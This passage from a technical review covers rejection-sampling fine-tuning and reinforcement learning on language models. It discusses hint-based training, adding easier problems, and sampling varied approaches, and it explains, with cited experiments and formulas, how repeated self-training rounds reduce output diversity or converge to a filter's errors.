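where p is the success rate without the hint and p_h the rate with it. If the hint raises success to 50% and ρ = 2, the model must already have a success rate of at least 6.8% without it. At ρ = 6, the guarantee shrinks to 0.12%. A suggestion to try factoring an expression should have low reliance, while writing out the factors should have high reliance.

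The hint-writing model gets a higher reward for hints that produce both successes and failures with low reliance. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide ρ by the length of the solution, so the bound guides the training but doesn't guarantee its result. The method beat both GRPO and earlier hint methods on two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### Adding easier problems

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a puzzle of adjustable difficulty to study problems that a model never solves. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each.

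A variant of GRPO left the success rate at zero, as expected. Three methods designed for cases where success is rare also left it at zero. Two of them score intermediate steps, and the third rewards at least one success among several attempts. All four worked on a graph with three branches of three nodes, which the model could solve about 20% of the time before training.

Scoring the steps failed because a step's score depends on whether attempts continued from that step succeed, and none did. Prakash and Buvanesh then let more capable models make those attempts, which gave a signal for 50–60% of the steps. The original model still did not learn, and its answers often degenerated into repetition.

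Adding easier problems worked without any change to the learning algorithm. When half the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones as well. Even easier graphs did not help. When the added graphs had two branches, the model often explored only two branches. When their branches had two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. A mixture of all the difficulties also worked, so the developer does not have to find the right difficulty.

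Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately left out fine-tuning on written solutions, and a puzzle may not represent mathematics or programming. Even so, methods that also use failures got stuck too, which is evidence against blaming unsolved problems on training only on successes.

Leaving out hard problems does not always make the trained model much worse. Yu and colleagues kept the total number of attempts roughly constant and found that training on 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked about as well as training on 16,000 problems with four each. However, they measured this on whole benchmarks, where a failure to improve on the hardest problems can go unnoticed.

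### Sampling distinct approaches

Gurung and colleagues tested programming problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had solved at most twice in 64 independent attempts. They collected 1,833 such problems for training from the Cobalt dataset. For each problem, they asked the model for several approaches and then had it write a solution following each one, instead of sampling solutions independently.

The approaches came from two methods. In Verbalized Sampling, the model lists approaches with estimated probabilities. In GROOT, it draws up a tree of possible decisions and picks different paths through it. The training data paired each solution with the original problem, without the instruction to use a particular approach.

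With four samples per problem, GROOT solved 155 of the training problems, while independent sampling solved 42, or 60 at a temperature of 1.5. The table gives results after fine-tuning, in percent, for similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks.

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 independent samples, correct only | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
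| 64 independent samples at temperature 1.5, correct only | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 4 GROOT samples, correct only | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| 4 GROOT samples, incorrect only | 1.1 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| 4 Verbalized Sampling samples, correct only | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| 4 Verbalized Sampling samples, incorrect only | 1.1 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

The run with 64 samples at high temperature solved 379 training problems, more than twice as many as GROOT, but produced a much weaker model, so GROOT's advantage does not come simply from solving more problems. All the correct-only runs used the same filter and loss, so the difference came from how they sampled, as the settings explanation predicts. Variety may not be the only cause, since asking for an approach first also makes the model plan before it writes.

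The incorrect-only results are more surprising, but the amount of data may partly explain them. GROOT's correct set can contain at most 620 programs, four for each solved problem, while its incorrect set can contain thousands.

Gurung and colleagues did match the sizes in a second task, where the model plans the next passage of a story. A plan succeeded if it made the real passage at least 10% easier to predict, as measured by perplexity. The chance of at least one success in eight plans was 7.5% after training on GROOT's worst plans, 6.8% after training on good independent ones and 10.6% after training on GROOT's good ones. Training on GROOT's varied but bad plans therefore still worked slightly better than training on good but uniform ones, but filtering GROOT's plans for quality made a larger difference.

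On the two other benchmarks, a stronger teacher did not make up for the lack of variety. In runs with a longer answer limit, independent samples from a 235-billion-parameter model raised pass@64 to 13.4%, while the small model's own samples raised it to 20.1% with GROOT and 22.8% with Verbalized Sampling. On Cobalt's own test problems, the teacher's samples did about as well, at 39.3% compared with 39.5% for GROOT and 40.3% for Verbalized Sampling.

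The advantage also lasted through later reinforcement learning. Pass@64 on the other benchmarks was then 18.0% for the model that started from GROOT's samples, 16.0% for Verbalized Sampling and 10.9% for independent samples. But when Gurung and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nemotron3-Nano-4B, all starting points led to similar final performance, and the varied samples only helped the model reach it sooner.

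## Loss of diversity and decline over repeated rounds

A model can become more accurate per attempt and still solve fewer problems when given several attempts. Suppose it solves each of two problems 40% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 0.40 to 0.45, but pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, falls from 0.98 to 0.50.

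Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, saw success rates split in this way during ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They trained Gemma-2-2B for ten passes over rewritten school mathematics problems and sampled 100 answers to each test problem. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@32 peaked early, as more and more problems had a success rate near zero or one. The model had come to put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning per problem. Where that line was wrong, further attempts mostly repeated the error. Dang and colleagues derive a bound that shows the effect:

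$$\text{average pass@}k \ \le\ 1-\left((1-\bar p)^2+\mathrm{Var}(p)\right)^{k/2}$$

Here p̄ and Var(p) are the mean and variance of the success rate across problems. The bound is exact at k = 2. In the example, the variance rises from 0 to 0.2025, so pass@2 falls from 0.64 to 0.495 even though p̄ increases.

### Early evidence

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early case. Touvron and colleagues at Meta built their chat model in successive versions, using a reward model to pick the best of several answers to each prompt. Up to the third version, they trained each version only on samples from the one before. The third was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. They then added the best samples from all earlier versions and reported that this fixed the problem. But they gave no figures and judged the poems informally, so this is weak evidence for keeping earlier data.

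In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of repeated rounds on Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round of their method, ReST-EM, they sampled 32 answers to each of 7,500 MATH problems, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from the programming benchmark APPS. They then started again from the base model and trained it on the accepted samples. On MATH, the larger model reached 41.0% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. On APPS, the second round lowered the test score.

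Accuracy on the training problems kept rising on both benchmarks, so Singh and colleagues suspected that the model had overfitted to the smaller APPS set. A faulty filter is less likely to have caused the drop in the APPS test score, because test suites also determined that score, and a model that had merely become better at passing them should not have scored lower.

Repeated rounds seem to do more than supply extra data. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, three rounds reached 41.9% on MATH, while a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, though this gap could be due to variation between runs. Fine-tuning also raised the larger model's pass@k at every k tested, usually most at k = 1, so training on successes alone does not always lower pass@k.

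Two of their settings may have helped. They kept at most ten solutions per problem, so a problem with 32 successes outweighed a problem with one success by ten to one instead of 32 to one. This limits the bias toward easy problems, but they did not measure its effect separately. They did compare restarting from the base model with continuing from the latest one. Scores on APPS were similar, but restarting gave much better scores on HumanEval, which was not in the training data. Restarting seems to protect other skills more than it improves performance on the trained task.

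In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) first fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the solutions supplied with each benchmark. In each round after that, they sampled 50 answers per problem and trained the latest model further on the correct ones. Across four benchmarks covering common-sense questions, mathematics and programming, accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds.

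Mistral-7B's sampled answers also became less diverse in their word sequences, their meaning and, in mathematics, their equations. Diversity fell even among the correct answers, so removing failures cannot fully explain the decline. The loss of variety in wording and meaning may partly reflect a more uniform style, but a loss of distinct equations is closer to a loss of methods.

Wu and colleagues then looked at problems that a later model solved but the first fine-tuned model got wrong with its most likely answer. Given up to 64 attempts, the first model solved nearly all of them. The extra rounds had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Repeated training on GSM8K also lowered the model's accuracy on the algebra problems in MATH.

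### Training on failures as well

If the loss of diversity comes from ignoring failures, methods that use them should largely avoid it. Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO, which also trains on failures, with RAFT and an improved version, RAFT++, which both train only on successes. RAFT takes several training steps on each batch of samples, so the model drifts away from the version that generated them. RAFT++ corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. It also uses clipping, which stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times the original value.

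The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Uses failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Entropy fell faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO on both models. RAFT++ learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. This fits the explanation Xiong and colleagues prefer, but GRPO finished only 0.2 and 0.8 points ahead on the two models. The corrections in RAFT++ added more, 3.8 and 1.7 points, without using any failed responses.

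Xiong and colleagues also found that raising the clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 on the Llama model made entropy more stable and improved later training. The limit mainly restricts rare tokens. At 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. The clipping limit therefore accounts for part of the narrowing. Some of the faster fall in entropy may also be harmless, since RAFT++ removed failures faster early on. Xiong and colleagues measured average accuracy, not pass@k, so their results do not show how much of the fall was harmless.

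Training on wrong answers can even harm the model. Xiong and colleagues also trained the Llama model with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, giving each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer −1. Dropping the problems whose sampled answers were all wrong improved training more than any other change they tried. They attribute most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to the fact that GRPO already ignores such problems.

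The case for using failures is stronger in small models. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, compared RAFT and GRPO on 1,800 GSM8K problems. With RAFT, the rewards and answer lengths of Qwen2.5-0.5B collapsed within 20 steps. The model's average on five English mathematics benchmarks fell from 19.8% to 8.7%, while GRPO raised it to 25.6%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version did not collapse, and averaged 36.0% with RAFT and 37.3% with GRPO. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 19.0% with RAFT and 20.1% with GRPO.

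Carrino and colleagues also ran GRPO with all the negative weights set to zero, changing only whether the model learned from failures. The 0.5-billion-parameter model again became unstable and ended at 17.0%. This is good evidence that learning from failures can stabilise training. However, the reward may have contributed to the collapse. It gave 0.1 points for correct formatting alone, so when all eight answers to a problem were wrong, RAFT could still select a well-formatted one. The experiment tracked accuracy, reward and answer length, so it gives better evidence about stability than about diversity.

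Methods that train on failures as well as successes also lose diversity. Wu and colleagues tested direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of right and wrong answers, and found that diversity fell over repeated rounds, though by one measure slightly less than with rejection sampling fine-tuning. Kruszewski and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. GRPO greatly raised pass@1, but the original model overtook the trained one by pass@16. The trained model also failed, in 256 attempts, to solve some problems that the original model had solved. On one problem, all 16 of its sampled proofs were identical.

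Dang and colleagues study a simple model with several equally good strategies and one bad one. They prove that, with small enough steps, both REINFORCE and GRPO end up using a single good strategy unless a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Their version of REINFORCE gives successes a reward of 1 and failures 0, so it makes the same kind of update as RAFT with one step per fresh batch.

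The average update shows why. If S is the current success rate, REINFORCE raises the score of a good strategy i in proportion to

$$p_i(1-S)$$

For methods A and B from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 and S = 0.40, this gives 0.18 and 0.03. A's push is six times B's, so its lead grows. Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, does not change the direction of this average update. Once the model stops producing failures, the average push is zero, but chance still moves the probabilities until one strategy takes over.

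With the penalty, REINFORCE ends with the good strategies in their original proportions. The Lean results are consistent with this. When Kruszewski and colleagues added a strong penalty to GRPO, only three problems became unsolvable, though fewer became easy than without it.

### Repeated selection

If the model fits the accepted samples exactly instead of taking these small steps, one round with a yes/no filter removes every failure but doesn't change the odds of A to B. A second round changes nothing, because the filter then accepts every sample.

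Finite samples break this balance. Method B is absent from a set of four attempts 81% of the time, and if the model fits those samples completely, it stops producing B and no later round can recover it. Suppose each round trains on n accepted samples per problem and the model reproduces their proportions exactly. The chance that two answers to the same problem use different methods is then multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n each round. After five rounds, 24% of the original chance remains with n = 4 and 92% with n = 64. A real model trains on many problems at once, so a method missing from the samples for one problem can survive through the others, and the loss should be slower than this calculation suggests.

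Best-of-n narrows the model even without sampling error. If F is the share of answers that score below a given answer, one exact round turns F into Fⁿ. A second round starts from the new distribution and gives

$$(F^n)^n = F^{n^2}$$

T rounds of best-of-n therefore amount to a single round of best-of-n^T. Five rounds of best-of-4 select as strongly as one round of best-of-1,024. With best-of-4, an answer at the 90th percentile of reward becomes 2.9 times as common after one round, but after three it is a twelfth as common as at the start. Even good answers disappear because the reward model scores others slightly higher. When n is small in each round, the developer can also underestimate the total strength of selection, which matters if the reward model has exploitable flaws.

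Restarting from the base model does not prevent this compounding, because the training samples still come from the latest model. Tied scores prevent it, as when a yes/no filter scores all accepted answers equally. Yi and colleagues cite a related proof by Ferbach and colleagues that repeated selection with a reward function drives the model toward the highest-scoring answers and eliminates the rest.

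### Repeated passes over the same answers

Self-training need not narrow a model when there is no selection at all. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* gives a short proof. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\right]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

so the average update pushes the model in no direction. Adding a yes/no filter changes the result to the gradient of the acceptance rate, which pushes the model toward answers that pass. That push disappears once every answer passes. In both cases, the argument covers only the average first step, not the random error from a finite sample or from further steps on the same data.

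*Temperature, Not Knowledge* tests this with five rounds of self-training on Qwen3-1.7B, using trivia and search questions and no correctness filter. In the standard loop, the model trained twice on each answer and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability. The model's entropy on its own answers fell by 60% between the first and fifth rounds of sampling.

| Training loop | Entropy kept per round | Runs |
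|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, unlikely tokens cut off | 79.5% | 3 |
| Two passes, no cut-off | 85.6% | 1 |
| Half the answers, two passes | 88.1% | 3 |
| One pass, unlikely tokens cut off | 94.4% | 3 |
| One pass, no cut-off | 100.3% | 1 |

Training repeatedly on the same answers caused most of the loss of entropy. Training once on all the answers preserved more entropy than training twice on half of them, though both take the same number of steps, so the benefit does not come simply from less training. The sampling cut-off also had a self-reinforcing effect. When one token had at least 95% of the probability, the program could choose no other, and this was the case for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds.

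The decisive result, in which entropy stayed flat, comes from a single run. The experiment also used no filter, so it cannot show how a single pass affects the trade-off between accuracy and diversity in rejection sampling fine-tuning. Still, it is strong evidence that ordinary settings can make a model's outputs less diverse even without selection, since the standard loop and the single-pass loop each ran three times with similar results. A single pass requires no extra compute, so it is an easy remedy to try.

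Selecting answers by the model's own confidence made the narrowing worse. In a test that was also run only once, the model retained 83.0% of its entropy per round when the experimenters kept only the more confident half of the answers, compared with 88.1% when they kept a random half.

When a developer has already trained for many passes, averaging checkpoints (saved copies of the model's parameters) may recover some of the lost diversity. Dang and colleagues averaged a checkpoint from early in fine-tuning with a later one, with equal weight. On GSM8K, this almost fully restored pass@k and raised pass@1. Sampling at a higher temperature also improved pass@k but lowered accuracy per attempt. The averaged model was also a better starting point for GRPO, reaching higher accuracy with less data.

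Averaging needs only a saved checkpoint and no further training. But Dang and colleagues tested it on ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and most of their experiments used models of 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. Averaging also cannot restore a method that both checkpoints have lost, so it may help less after many rounds of rejection sampling.

### Convergence to the filter's errors

Unfiltered self-training can cause model collapse, in which rare outputs drop out of the finite samples and errors accumulate from round to round. One remedy is to keep the original real data and add the new data to it. Yi and colleagues credit Gerstgrasser and colleagues, among others, with showing that accumulating data keeps the error within bounds. This protects the model from collapse but does not by itself bring it closer to the truth.

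A filter adds a steady pull. In the linear regression setting, let D_k be the average squared distance between the learner's estimate after k rounds and the filter's own estimate, θ_c. Yi and colleagues prove that

$$D_k \ \le\ \rho^{2k} D_0 + d\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{n_{k-1}}+\frac{\rho^{3}}{n_{k-2}}+\dots+\frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_0}\right)$$

Here d is the number of coefficients, σ² is the noise in the data, n_j is the number of accepted samples per direction in round j, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the influence of the starting point. At ρ = 0.8, only about 1% of it remains after ten rounds. The second term is sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted samples grows without limit. The distance then shrinks to zero, even if θ_c is wrong. Without a filter, ρ would be 1 and the influence of the starting point would never fade, but nothing would move the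 estimate toward the truth either.

Yi and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model that generates handwritten digits. The model started with 500 real images and then trained for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. With a filter trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off. With weaker filters, it levelled off earlier or declined. The image generator and the procedure stayed the same, which supports the filter explanation.

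Their language-model test is less informative about decline. They trained SmolLM2-135M to summarise news articles over 15 rounds, each time keeping the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its scores rose and then stabilised, while the scores of a version trained without the filter fluctuated around their starting level. The filter and the final test used the same measure of word overlap, so the filter had no bias relative to the test, and the theory predicts no decline in that case. The model also wrote only its most likely summary of each article, so the experiment could not show whether it had lost the ability to write other good ones.
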